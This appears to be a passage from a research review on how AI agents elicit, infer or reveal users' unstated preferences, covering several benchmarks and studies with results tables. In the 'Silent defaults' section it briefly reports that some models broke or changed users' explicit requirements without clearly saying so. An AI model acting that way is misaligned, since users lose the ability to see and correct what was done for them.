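In one simulation with nine features, the look-ahead strategies uncovered about 70 percent of users' hidden preferences, compared with 17 percent for showing extreme options and 5 percent for showing diverse ones. But the simulated users revealed preferences exactly when the principle predicts that people will, so the real test was on FlatFinder, a website for students looking for housing.

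In the winter of 2004–2005, 63 active users of the site saw either six best matches or three best matches and three suggestions. Those with suggestions went on to state 1.46 further preferences on average, compared with 0.64 for the others, in about the same number of rounds. In a supervised study, 40 students used both versions, in one order or the other, and then read through 100 listings to identify their true favourite. The share who had found it was:

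| Order | After the first version | After the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions, then with | 45% | 80% |
| With suggestions, then without | 72% | 67% |

The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 78 percent, compares 45 percent with 80 percent. But the students who reached 80 percent were searching for the second time, so it is fairer to compare first attempts, which were 45 and 72 percent. Students also needed fewer rounds with suggestions (4.15) than without them (5.92).

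Some students did not find their favourite on the first attempt. Of those who then stated more preferences, 83 percent found it on the second attempt, compared with 45 percent of the rest. This fits the idea that suggestions help by drawing out preferences, although a statistical test of that explanation was inconclusive.

### Learning from a slightly better result

Users sometimes replace a result with one they like better without saying what was wrong with it. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, analysed how much a system can learn from such replacements. In each round, the system shows a result, such as a flight, and the user returns a better one, which need not be the best available.

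The system describes each object by a list of numbers, φ, one for each feature. The user's satisfaction with an object is the sum of these numbers multiplied by weights, *v*, that the system does not know. It keeps its own estimate, *w*ₜ, always shows the object that scores highest under it, and updates it after each correction:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ + φ(*z*ₜ) − φ(*y*ₜ)

Suppose the features are the price in hundreds of euros and the number of connections, and both weights start at zero. The agent shows a flight for 200 euros with one connection, and the traveller swaps it for a nonstop flight at 240. The new flight's price is 0.4 higher and it has one fewer connection, so the weights become +0.4 for price and −1 for connections. The agent now favours fewer connections, but it also wrongly favours higher prices. Next time it shows a nonstop flight for 300 euros, and the traveller swaps it for a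 nonstop flight at 220. The weight on price falls by 0.8 to −0.4, so the agent now correctly favours both lower prices and fewer connections.

The guarantee depends on how much better the returned object is. If *b*ₜ is the best object available and *U* is the user's satisfaction, the replacement must close at least a fraction α of the gap:

*U*(*z*ₜ) − *U*(*y*ₜ) ≥ α × (*U*(*b*ₜ) − *U*(*y*ₜ)) − ξₜ

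If the traveller values the flight on screen at 40 and the best one at 100, then with α = 0.1 the replacement must be worth at least 46. The term ξₜ, which is never negative, records any shortfall when the user does worse than that. The system does not need to know α. Its average regret, meaning how far the shown objects fall short of the best ones, then satisfies:

Regret after *T* rounds ≤ (1/(α*T*)) × Σₜ ξₜ + 2*R*‖*v*‖ / (α√*T*)

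*R* is the maximum length of the feature list, treated as a vector, and ‖*v*‖ is the length of the user's weights. In the proof, each correction moves the system's weights towards the user's by exactly the amount of satisfaction it adds. But the weights cannot grow longer than 2*R*√*T*, because each shown object had the highest score when the system chose it. The total improvement from corrections is therefore at most 2*R*‖*v*‖√*T*. Dividing this by *T* and by α gives the second term of the bound.

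Small improvements are therefore enough, but the system may need many of them. Halving the second term takes four times as many rounds, and Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no method can beat this rate in general. A search engine gets that much feedback quickly. A traveller who corrects four bookings a year would take 25 years to provide 100 corrections, and the agent would have to keep what it learned from each trip.

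The corrections need not be deliberate. In an earlier study, 16 students each used Google to answer ten questions. Shivaswamy and Joachims took the data from that study and moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the list. Five assessors judged the new order better for about 60 percent of queries and worse for about 10 percent. Clicks were informative even when students had unknowingly received the results in reverse order. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) proves a similar bound for robots whose users' corrections improve a movement only on average.

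A traveller who has seen only one itinerary has no alternative to choose, so he can only say what is wrong with it. He may also object to something the agent does not track. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) points out that coactive learning assumes a complete set of features from the start, and adds critiques so that the system can learn new features as well as new weights.

### Training a language model to help users discover what they want

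Critiquing systems relied on catalogues with listed features, and no such list exists for an essay. In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models to help in such cases. They describe a user who asks for a personal essay and dislikes the draft without knowing why. She cannot say what tone she wants when asked. She finds a more emotional version too much and a toned-down one too distant. She realises only then that she wants the essay to reveal a lot about her but stay emotionally restrained.

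The training uses a simulated user whose intents form a tree, with broad ones at the top and more specific ones below. "Includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet" and then to "includes a cat". A language model builds each tree by listing the requirements that an existing story, article or drawing meets, then making them more abstract in stages.

The simulated user starts with a few broad intents and can mention only those it has discovered. It can discover a narrower intent only after discovering the broader one above it. The assistant can reveal an intent by asking about it specifically or by showing something that satisfies it. Several near misses can also reveal it, because people learn from seeing what they do not want. For each reply, the assistant earns one point per newly discovered intent and loses up to one point for excessive length.

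The researchers compared the result with CollabLLM, a model that others had trained mainly to ask clarifying questions. Both started from the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The scores give the percentage of intents discovered within five turns, leaving out those that every model or no model uncovered:

| Task | Original model | CollabLLM | DiscoverLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 38.2 | 37.3 | 42.4 |
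| Technical writing | 49.1 | 45.8 | 49.0 |
| Drawing | 45.6 | 43.0 | 51.6 |

The model trained to ask did slightly worse than the original model on all three tasks. The simulation's rules partly explain this, because a simulated user who has not yet thought of a cat cannot answer "What type of pet?" But DiscoverLLM also matched or beat the other models when tested with CollabLLM's own simulated user, who has a complete goal from the start. One version of DiscoverLLM scored 54.6 on a mixed set of tasks it was not trained on, including travel plans, while CollabLLM scored 45.3.

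Offering more options did not always help. An early version, trained only on sample conversations, offered options or asked questions turn after turn. The version that discovered the most preferences in creative writing alternated between offering alternatives and developing one of them, because a detailed option can reveal more specific preferences.

In the human study, 75 people each wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84 percent rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 percent for the original model and 72 percent for the original model with instructions to help users explore. With about 25 people per assistant, the gap between 84 and 80 percent amounts to one person. Some participants felt that DiscoverLLM had anticipated their thoughts, while others found its options overwhelming. The study did not include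 CollabLLM, so it does not establish whether people do better with a model that shows them results than with one that asks them questions.

### When the options shape the preference

Slovic argued that people build preferences from whatever is in front of them. If so, an option that seems to reveal a preference may have helped create it. Viappiani and colleagues describe one form of this, called anchoring. Shoppers compare each product with the others on display, so they may settle for the best of those and stop searching.

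Their rent figures are open to a similar doubt. With suggestions, students chose housing that cost an average of 570 francs, 7 percent more than the 532 francs without them. The researchers take this as a sign of satisfaction, reasoning that people pay more only for something they like better. A sceptic could reply that the suggestions led students to want things they would have been happy without. The students read all the listings afterwards, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because they had already seen the suggestions.

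Simulations like DiscoverLLM's cannot detect whether an assistant is steering what the user wants, because the tree fixes in advance everything the user could come to want. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant has more influence over real users who start with no direction. They also warn that people find it hard to think beyond a polished result, and that language models tend to offer options that are too similar. An AI travel agent, for example, might present three versions of the same trip.

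The usual reply is that designers can vary the options deliberately. One method Pu and Chen describe scores each candidate on how well it fits the stated preferences and how much it differs from the options already selected, with more weight on fit as the user nears a decision. Another adds variety only when the user picks the same option twice in a row, which suggests that the search has stalled. In simulations, this second method shortened sessions by up to 76 percent compared with always showing the closest matches.

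However, varying the results helps only when they differ in ways that are still undecided. DiscoverLLM did not improve on the original model in technical writing, and Kim and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it varied structural conventions the articles had to follow anyway.

Questions can also steer users, so steering is not a reason to prefer them to showing a result. A question about types of housing led the student to ask for an apartment she did not particularly want. Showing deliberately varied options at least lets a traveller compare a cheap connection with a nonstop flight before forming a view, but the agent still decides which flights he sees and which facts, such as a visa requirement, appear beside them.

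## The case for inferring what the user would want

Travellers who book through an agent do not specify that the flight should leave from the city they live in, that they need enough time to reach the connecting gate, or that the ticket should carry the name in their passport. They expect anyone competent to know these things. People who favour inference argue that most unstated constraints are ordinary ones like these, so an agent can fill them in without help. When it does so correctly, the user doesn't have to answer a question, as they would if the agent asked, or review a draft, as they would if it showed one, and has no mistake to correct.

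An agent that infers what the user would want assumes default values for preferences that nobody has stated. It can base these defaults on traces that people have left in their surroundings, a general rule of caution, the user's past, or what other users want.

### How contract law fills gaps

Judges have long had to fill gaps in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which looks complete but doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. People leave such gaps because they cannot foresee everything, and covering every possibility would cost too much. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers leave gaps in an AI system's goals for the same reasons, and should treat them as routine.

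The law fills gaps in contracts with default rules, and the reference article *Contract Law* distinguishes two kinds. A majoritarian default is the term most parties would have chosen, so most can leave it in place. A penalty default, also called an information-forcing default, encourages parties to say what they want by giving them a term they are not meant to keep. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner developed the theory of penalty defaults in 1989.

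A travel agent could use both kinds of default. It might assume an economy seat because most travellers want one. It might also assume hand luggage only, although many travellers check a bag, and say so when it accepts the request. A traveller with a suitcase then has a reason to speak up without being asked. But a penalty default has this effect only on people who know about it.

Many implied contract terms never reach a court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room and says nothing about vases. When a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, because breaking it could cost her money, hurt her reputation or disturb her peace of mind. A robot with the same contract as its goal would knock the vase over. They conclude that AI systems need to be able to predict what the surrounding community would condemn, which they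 distinguish from learning an individual's preferences. The worker can know that people object to broken vases without knowing anything about this vase's owner.

That was a research agenda in 2018. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested how well language models do a related task. They took real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to work out its effect from the rest of the document. In one scenario, a musician cancels a show after an injury, and the reader must decide whether the agency that booked him still gets its commission. Under the hidden clause, the agency gets its commission unless its own gross negligence caused the cancellation.

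Lay readers chose correctly about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance, and experienced lawyers did so 59 percent of the time. The language models were right 88 percent of the time and also did well on more than 100 other contracts. Arbel and Hoffman attribute about two-thirds of this success to general expectations about how such deals work and one-third to the particular contract's wording. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal and right about 60 percent of the time when it was idiosyncratic.

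These results support the claim that ordinary gaps are predictable. They apply best to unspoken preferences, because the parties had already agreed on an answer, which the researchers hid. A contract may also contain more clues to a clause the parties wrote than to one they never considered. Arbel and Hoffman say their test reveals little about cases where the parties disagreed or would have disagreed. It reveals equally little about a traveller who hasn't formed a view yet.

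### What the state of the world reveals

An agent can also infer what people want from what they have already done. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people arrange the places they use to suit themselves. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a fragile vase on the way. The vase is intact although Alice has been moving around the room, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

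Some invented numbers show how the inference works. Suppose the robot initially assigns a 50 percent probability to Alice caring about the vase. If she doesn't care, she has a 10 percent chance of breaking it each time she crosses the room. If she does, the chance is 1 percent. After 30 crossings, the vase would survive with probability 0.9³⁰ = 0.04 if she didn't care and 0.99³⁰ = 0.74 if she did. Since it has survived, the probability that she cares is 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.04), or about 95 percent. After only five crossings, it would be 62 percent. If nobody enters the room, an intact vase is no evidence, and the probability stays at 50 percent.

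Shah and colleagues' method applies the same reasoning to every feature of the surroundings at once. As in an assistance game, θ determines how good each outcome is for the human. The robot sees only the present state, *s*₀, and considers every history τ that could have led to it:

*P*(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ *P*(τ | θ), over all histories τ that end in *s*₀

The method calculates the probability of each history by assuming that Alice nearly always takes an action that is much better than the alternatives and chooses almost at random between actions of similar value. It then searches for a θ that makes the present state likely, favouring values of θ that were plausible beforehand. Finally, it adds the inferred preferences to the explicit instruction, weighted to balance the two.

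The method can find things to do as well as things to avoid. In one test, the robot had no instructions, but it saw two apples in a basket near some trees and inferred that it should pick more. In another, one of two batteries was missing and a toy train was still running. The robot inferred both that Alice wanted the train to keep running and that she disliked having batteries around, since the evidence fitted either explanation. Both inferences happened to lead it to put the remaining battery in the train.

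What the robot infers also depends on how long it assumes Alice has been there. If it assumes she has taken only one or two steps, it learns little. If it assumes too long a period, it still learns what to avoid but may miss what she wants done. For example, two apples collected in 100 steps would suggest that she hardly cares about apples.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a spotless carpet, from which a robot can infer that people have avoided walking on it. An agent can make the same kind of inference from a calendar. If a traveller's weeks are full of meetings but her Thursday evenings have stayed free for a year, the agent has some reason to avoid a flight that lands late on a Thursday.

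Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, giving the robot a list of relevant features and exact knowledge of how its actions would change its surroundings. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed some of these restrictions by training models to reconstruct earlier actions from a later state. In simulations of moving bodies, its algorithm could reproduce a particular skill from a single snapshot of another system performing it. Neither experiment involved anything as varied as a person's calendar, where an empty evening might mean only that nobody has asked to meet.

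### Changing as little as possible

If people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, a change made by an agent that knows nothing else is more likely to make things worse than better. A simple default is therefore to complete the task and leave everything else alone. Zhang and colleagues' robot followed a version of this rule by treating unknown features as forbidden until the user gave permission.

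Researchers have defined "as little as possible" in different ways. One rule penalises any difference between the features of the starting state and those of the present one. Another, called relative reachability, penalises the agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Moving a chair is then acceptable because someone can move it back, but breaking a vase is not. Shah and colleagues compared both rules with their own method:

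| Test | Instruction only | Penalty for any difference | Relative reachability | Inference from the present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase near Alice's usual route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples without an instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries without an instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
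| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that avoided any difference from the starting state immediately broke the moving train, because that kept the train in the same place. Under both cautious rules, using a battery also counted as damage, although Alice would have wanted the robot to use it.

In the last test, caution worked better. Alice had never had a reason to go near the vase, so the intact vase was no evidence of her preferences. The robot that inferred her preferences walked through it when it knew where she had started. When it did not know, it considered more routes she might have taken, including some that passed the vase, and avoided the vase. A cautious default is most useful for things the user has never needed to protect, such as a hotel reservation that no previous agent had the power to cancel.

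Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield object that no general rule of minimal impact can be right. The mover may have a deadline that she can meet only by knocking over the vase. The boxes may contain equipment for trauma patients, which would matter far more than the vase. Or the vase may be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it will make recovery less likely. Choosing the right amount of caution therefore requires the same knowledge of people that the rule was supposed to replace.

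Minimal change also gives an agent little guidance on the task itself. An agent booking a flight would know to leave the hotel reservation alone, but not whether to choose a nonstop flight in the afternoon or a cheaper connection at dawn.

### What the user has wanted before

To make that choice, an agent can look to the user's own history. An agent with access to a traveller's past bookings might find that she has paid extra for a nonstop flight on nine trips out of ten. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, tests whether agents can tell when such evidence is sufficient. It divides the missing details of each task into those an agent can infer from consistent evidence in the user's activity history and those it can learn only by asking, such as the user's current circumstances. For example, the traveller's past bookings wouldn't show that her elderly father is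 coming this time and needs a rest halfway, which makes a nonstop flight the wrong choice.

An agent can also apply a user's preferences to tasks it has no records for. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) does this with a system called CLIPR, which turns a short conversation into a written list of rules. CLIPR starts with sample requests that have several reasonable answers, such as fetching a drink to go with a sandwich. A language model finds how the answers differ, asks the user about the differences it cannot yet settle, and writes down what it has learned. The agent then consults the rules whenever a request leaves room for choice.

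In a user study, 30 people each answered up to five open-ended questions about their kitchen preferences. The researchers then tested CLIPR on 14 situations like those it had prepared for and 41 that differed, some of which had nothing to do with kitchens but turned on the same underlying preference. They compared it with GATE, which keeps the raw conversation instead of writing rules, and with CIPHER, which learns from users' corrections:

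| Situations | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the samples | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| Different from the samples | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

Preferences from one setting did carry over to others, but GATE's nearly equal score on unfamiliar situations suggests that this doesn't require a list of rules. The researchers scored all three methods against a fixed preference profile, so the figures measure how well each method applied known preferences more than how well it would have predicted participants' own choices.

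Written rules may also save users from starting again when they change agents. In Hyk and Saisubramanian's simulations, many of the rules that one language model had written also worked with another. People can read and check the rules too. In the user study, 96.7 percent of participants agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately.

The inferred rules can still contain small errors. In a published excerpt, a participant asked to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and the system recorded a rule against caffeinated drinks after lunch. Under that rule, someone who eats at noon couldn't have coffee between lunch and 2 pm, even though she was happy to drink it then. CLIPR also assumes that preferences stay stable while the agent is in use, so it can keep applying a rule after the user's preference has changed.

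### What other users want

A new user has no history, and even a frequent traveller may have none that bears on the current task. An agent can then infer one preference from another, because preferences tend to come in groups. Suppose there are two equally common types of traveller. Among the first type, 90 percent travel with hand luggage only and 80 percent want a refundable ticket. Among the second, the figures are 10 and 20 percent. Before the agent knows anything about a traveller, it puts the chance that he wants a refundable ticket at 50 percent. If he says he has only hand luggage, the chance that he belongs to the first type rises to 90 percent, and the chance that he wants a refundable ticket rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent.

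*Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pep, a method built on this principle. Pep learns from other users' complete profiles how preferences correlate. For a new user, it chooses the questions with the highest expected information gain about the whole profile. After five questions, it predicts all the user's preferences, including those it never asked about, and passes these predictions to a language model that writes the response.

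The tests covered medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems, with 100 problems in each area and 50 simulated users per problem. The preferences concerned the way the response was written, such as its tone and its level of detail. Each problem had 20 to 30 features that could matter, of which a typical user cared about only two to four. In the scores below, 0 represents a response written without any knowledge of the user's preferences, and 100 represents one written with the full profile:

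| Method | Questions | Medical | Mathematical | Social | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with instructions to ask | 5 | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Language model trained to ask | 5 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Average preferences of other users | 0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Pep | 5 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

The third row is strong evidence for inference. An assistant that asked nothing and gave everyone what the average user wanted achieved about three-quarters of the possible improvement. It beat the model trained to ask in three of the four areas, and Pep's five questions added only four to six points. Both language models in the comparison had just eight billion parameters, so a stronger model might gain more from asking.

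Pep's advantage over the average came from its information about how preferences go together. When Bose and colleagues removed that information, asking more questions helped very little, because each answer revealed only one preference. How Pep chose its questions mattered less. With questions picked at random, it needed six to do as well as it otherwise did with five.

### When the user is unusual

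An assistant can do well on average and still fail the same people every time. Bose and colleagues describe two people who ask an assistant what to do about a headache. One is a marathon runner with a race the next day, who wants fast relief and would be happy to take ibuprofen. The other is pregnant and should not take it. She doesn't know this, so she won't mention her pregnancy and will see nothing wrong with the advice. An assistant that recommends what suits most people helps the runner but endangers the pregnant woman.

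The contract experiment shows how quickly the risk grows. If an agent is right about 60 percent of the time on each idiosyncratic preference, and its errors are independent, it will satisfy a user with three such preferences only about 22 percent of the time (0.6³). A user with ordinary wishes would rarely notice a mistake. Bose and colleagues also warn that patterns learned from a population can carry social biases. For instance, an agent might offer worse hotels to people from poorer districts because their neighbours had booked such hotels.

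Defenders of inference can reply that a person would often guess worse. Even on idiosyncratic contract terms, Arbel and Hoffman's models outperformed every group of human readers. But those models had the whole contract, and their accuracy fell when the researchers withheld it. A request like "Book me a flight to Lisbon on Friday" contains far fewer signs that the user is unusual.

An agent can look for those signs in the user's records, but this reduces the user's privacy, and the records that reveal an unusual need are often the most sensitive ones. A travel-booking agent that reads a user's messages may learn that she avoids morning flights because of a medical treatment. If the booking confirmation includes that reason, her employer could see it along with the receipt. Bose and colleagues call for consent and for removing identifying details from the data. A short list of rules such as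 CLIPR's also exposes less than a full history, since the agent needs to know only that she prefers to fly after noon.

### Silent defaults and stated ones

A user can correct a default only if she knows that the agent has used one. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, with a simulated user who had more information to give. Most GPT and Claude models, apart from some smaller versions, tended to state their assumptions. Qwen's and Google's models more often filled in missing information without asking or telling the user. Song and colleagues describe a traveller who relies on public transport and books accommodation based on a travel plan, then discovers that the plan assumes a car.

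When a user's requirements conflicted, GPT and Claude models generally explained the conflict and offered a workable alternative. Qwen's and especially Google's models more often broke or changed a requirement without clearly saying so. Silently changing a requirement is worse than silently choosing a default, because it overrides something the user explicitly asked for.

Some tests let an assistant act on assumptions without telling the user. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that remember how users like to interact, includes users who want no questions. For them, the right behaviour is to choose a defensible option from the records and proceed. The assistant notes its assumptions where the user cannot see them, and the grading instructions forbid deducting points for omitting them from the reply. This respects the user's wish not to answer questions, but the user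 may still want to know what the assistant assumed.

The usual answer to the objection is that an agent can act on a default and state it. Bose and colleagues recommend telling users when a response relies on inference and giving them a way to correct it. For a flight, one sentence would do: "I assumed hand luggage only; a suitcase would add 45 euros." The traveller doesn't have to reply if the assumption is right, and the price helps him decide whether to object if it is wrong. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest that when an explicit instruction conflicts with what the surroundings imply, the robot could point out the conflict to Alice and ask her about it.

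An agent booking a trip cannot list every assumption it has made, down to the passport name and the home airport, because the user would stop reading. It has to pick the assumptions that could plausibly be wrong and would change the result, which takes some of the same judgement as choosing a good question. Stating an assumption can also help users who could not have answered a question about it. For example, a traveller who has never heard of transit visas might check the rules if the agent told him it had assumed he didn't need one.

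## Whether users can answer before they have seen a result

People who favour asking users what they want and people who favour showing them a result disagree first about how much users know at the start. They therefore also disagree about how many missing preferences are unspoken and how many are triggered by seeing a result. Researchers have begun to measure this, mostly with simulated users.

### What shoppers can say without help

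Saracay and colleagues ran a small study with 25 people to check their division of features into search, experience and credence. Participants imagined that an AI agent was helping them buy a sweater, and filled in an online form covering ten features, including price, material, colour family, neckline and shoulder style. For each feature, they could type an answer, choose "I don't care", or ask for either examples or an explanation. Those who asked for help received it and then had a second chance to answer.

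All 25 participants asked for help with at least one feature. Eleven wanted examples for some features and explanations for others, and the other 14 wanted only one kind of help. Participants typed a preference in 85 percent of cases after asking for examples and in 75 percent after asking for an explanation. Requests for explanations clustered on a few technical features, such as the shoulder style.

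Few people, then, can answer every question about a sweater without seeing examples, or at least few choose to. The study is weaker evidence of how many questions they can answer, because a participant who wanted pictures for one feature out of ten counts the same as one who needed help with all ten. Asking for examples also took only a click, so some participants may have looked at the pictures even though they could have answered without them.

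The 85 and 75 percent figures are harder to interpret. The researchers counted any text in the box as a preference, so a guess counted as much as a firm demand. They didn't ask participants again a week later or offer them a sweater that went against what they had typed, so the figures don't show that the preferences were stable. The study also had no group that got a second chance to answer without seeing anything new, and some people in such a group might have come up with an answer too.

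One scoring rule works in the opposite direction. A participant who chose "I don't care" at the start counted as having a settled view, but one who chose it after seeing the examples did not count as having formed a preference, even though knowing that the neckline doesn't matter would help an agent.

The researchers recruited participants by word of mouth, and most were probably under 30. Only seven called themselves very familiar with sweaters, but nearly everyone has owned one. People would probably need more help with hiking boots, or with the rules for changing planes in a country they have never visited.

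### CoShop: a shopper who has to learn what matters

Saracay and colleagues also built a benchmark, CoShop, in which language-model agents serve a simulated shopper with these limitations. It covers clothes from H&M, films from MovieLens and books from Goodreads, with 100 shoppers for each. Every shopper stands for a real customer, and the target is an item that the customer recently bought or rated at least four stars out of five. A session has four stages:

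1. The agent talks with the shopper for up to five turns. It can ask 20 questions and show ten items.
2. It searches a catalogue of roughly 27,000 to 39,000 items.
3. It writes a report that recommends five of them.
4. The shopper picks one, judging only by the preferences formed so far.

The session succeeds if the shopper picks the target. Saracay and colleagues call the success rate "team accuracy", because the agent has to find the item and the shopper has to recognise it.

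The customer's purchase history determines what the shopper can say unaided. If a value is more than twice as common among the customer's purchases as in the catalogue, the program treats the feature as a search feature, which means the shopper can answer a question about it. For example, the shopper can answer a question about colour if 30 percent of the customer's clothes are black, compared with 10 percent of the catalogue. If the value is between half and twice as common, the shopper needs to see an example. If it is less than half as common, the shopper needs an explanation.

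Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 94.3 percent accurate when it received all the preferences in advance, and 27.6 percent accurate when it had to learn them in conversation. In another version of the test, where a question could bring out any preference, it averaged about 51 percent. Roughly 43 of the 67 lost percentage points therefore come from having only five turns to learn a long list of preferences, which averages 37 for clothes and 88 for films and books. The other 24 come from the shopper's inability to state some preferences when asked.

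The clothing results allow the fairest comparison between models, because some models failed on films and books even with full information. Claude Haiku 4.5 exceeded its context limit in 96 of 100 runs in each of those two domains.

| Model | All preferences given in advance | Shopper can answer any question | Some preferences need examples or explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 84% | 56% |
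| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% | 68% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 70% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 55% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 45% | 26% |

Every model lost between 19 and 33 points when the shopper could not answer everything. The pattern was less regular for films, where GPT-4.1 mini and gpt-oss-120b did slightly better when the shopper could not answer everything.

In Saracay and colleagues' clothing sessions, GPT-5.2 put the target item among its five recommendations 65 percent of the time, but the shopper chose it only 56 percent of the time. The researchers found two main causes of failure at the final choice. Some reports omitted or misdescribed features, so the shopper could not recognise the target. For most models, a bigger cause was that the shopper had formed too few preferences to tell the five items apart, and no model brought out more than 54 percent of her preferences.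 When the researchers replayed the choice with complete descriptions and a shopper who knew all her preferences, she picked the target more often than the agent had ranked it first.

The agents made poor use of their turns. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm something the shopper had already said. In a session about a plain black T-shirt, it asked whether he was "still set on" a crew neck, short sleeves, no pocket, no hood and no lining if the shirt had flowers on it. When agents showed items, they tended to repeat the features the shopper had mentioned and leave out ones that might have prompted a new preference. Replacing their descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue raised GPT-4.1 mini's average accuracy from 36 to 46 percent.

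Two of the models did worse when the researchers gave them the shopper's purchase history, which people who favour inference might expect to fill the gap. GPT-4.1 mini's average accuracy fell from 36 to 24 percent, even though the program had used that same history to work out what the shopper could say.

### Scores for triggered preferences

CoShop gives one score for the whole session, whereas *ACCORD* scores each of its four kinds of preference separately. In shopping, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.804 on firm preferences that the user had not mentioned and 0.226 on triggered ones. The other models showed a similar gap:

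| Model | Shopping: firm but unmentioned | Shopping: triggered | Travel: unachievable | Travel: triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.804 | 0.226 | 0.614 | 0.651 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.791 | 0.178 | 0.491 | 0.486 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.737 | 0.186 | 0.421 | 0.423 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.709 | 0.147 | 0.575 | 0.657 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.739 | 0.091 | 0.460 | 0.382 |

Triggered preferences were the hardest kind for every model in shopping. In travel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored lower on unachievable preferences, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 scored almost the same on the two kinds. The paper nevertheless concludes that triggered preferences are the hardest for every model in both domains.

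Triggered preferences were probably so much easier in travel than in shopping because there were fewer options. The shopping environment has about 1.2 million products. The travel environment offers about 14 options per booking, and only one meets all the user's preferences. An agent that gets the other preferences right will often book that option, and so satisfy a triggered preference that it never mentioned. The score depends on what the agent booked, so a lucky booking scores the same as one based on what the agent learned from the user.

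The shopping scores for triggered preferences are also based on only about 35 cases, since the 100 scenarios contain an average of 0.35 triggered preferences each. With so few cases, a score could easily be off by ten points or more, but it is very unlikely to be off by the 58 points that separate Claude Sonnet 4.5's two results.

*ACCORD* also tested a simple remedy. Before each step, the agent had to declare whether it was unsure about any relevant preference and, if so, talk to the user before doing anything else. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on triggered preferences in shopping barely changed (0.226 to 0.224), as did its overall score (0.711 to 0.715). GPT-5.1 improved from 0.178 to 0.297 on triggered preferences, or about four more preferences. Llama 3.1 70B used up its turns on questions, and the share of travel tasks it finished fell from 95.7 to 22.5 percent.

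The effect is probably weak because an agent can report only the doubts it has. In one of the benchmark's examples, a runner realises that she wants carbon-fibre plates in her shoes when the agent mentions a pair that has them. An agent that has never considered the plates will report that it is sure of her preferences.

### How much of the result follows from the rules

ACCORD and CoShop both set in advance what an agent can learn by asking. ACCORD's simulated user deflects general questions about triggered preferences, and CoShop's shopper says "I don't know yet" until the agent has shown or explained the right thing. DiscoverLLM's simulated user follows a similar rule. An agent that relies on general questions must therefore score badly, and its low score doesn't show that real people would have been unable to answer.

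Real people could probably state some of the scripted preferences before seeing a result. *ACCORD*'s sample traveller refuses to fly with United, Alaska or American Airlines, but says so only if the agent brings them up. Someone who avoids three airlines would normally name them when asked whether there were any to avoid, so this preference should be labelled unspoken. The sample shopper wants protein powder in a tub of exactly 19 servings, and reveals this only if the agent mentions that size. A real person is very unlikely to discover such a wish on hearing the number.

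CoShop has similar oddities. Its formula classes a book's author as a credence feature for all 100 readers, so none of them can ask for another novel by a favourite writer until the agent has explained who the writer is. An explanation counts only if it is at least a paragraph long, but the agents' instructions were to keep messages brief and to explain features "briefly". That conflict may be part of the reason all five models gave a median of zero explanations per session.

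The simulated users also made mistakes that counted against the agents. In *ACCORD*'s own checks, the simulated user revealed a triggered preference in only 75 to 78 percent of the cases where it should have, but almost always withheld preferences when it should. CoShop uses a language model to identify which features a question is about. When that model decided that a question concerned none of them, human annotators agreed in only 59 percent of cases, so the simulated shopper sometimes had no answer to a clear question.

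Saracay and colleagues tried to rule out misread questions by making agents name the catalogue feature behind every question. Accuracy fell sharply because the agents invented feature names that were not in the catalogue. The researchers conclude that misread questions are not the main cause of failure, but the test does not settle the point because it replaced one source of error with another.

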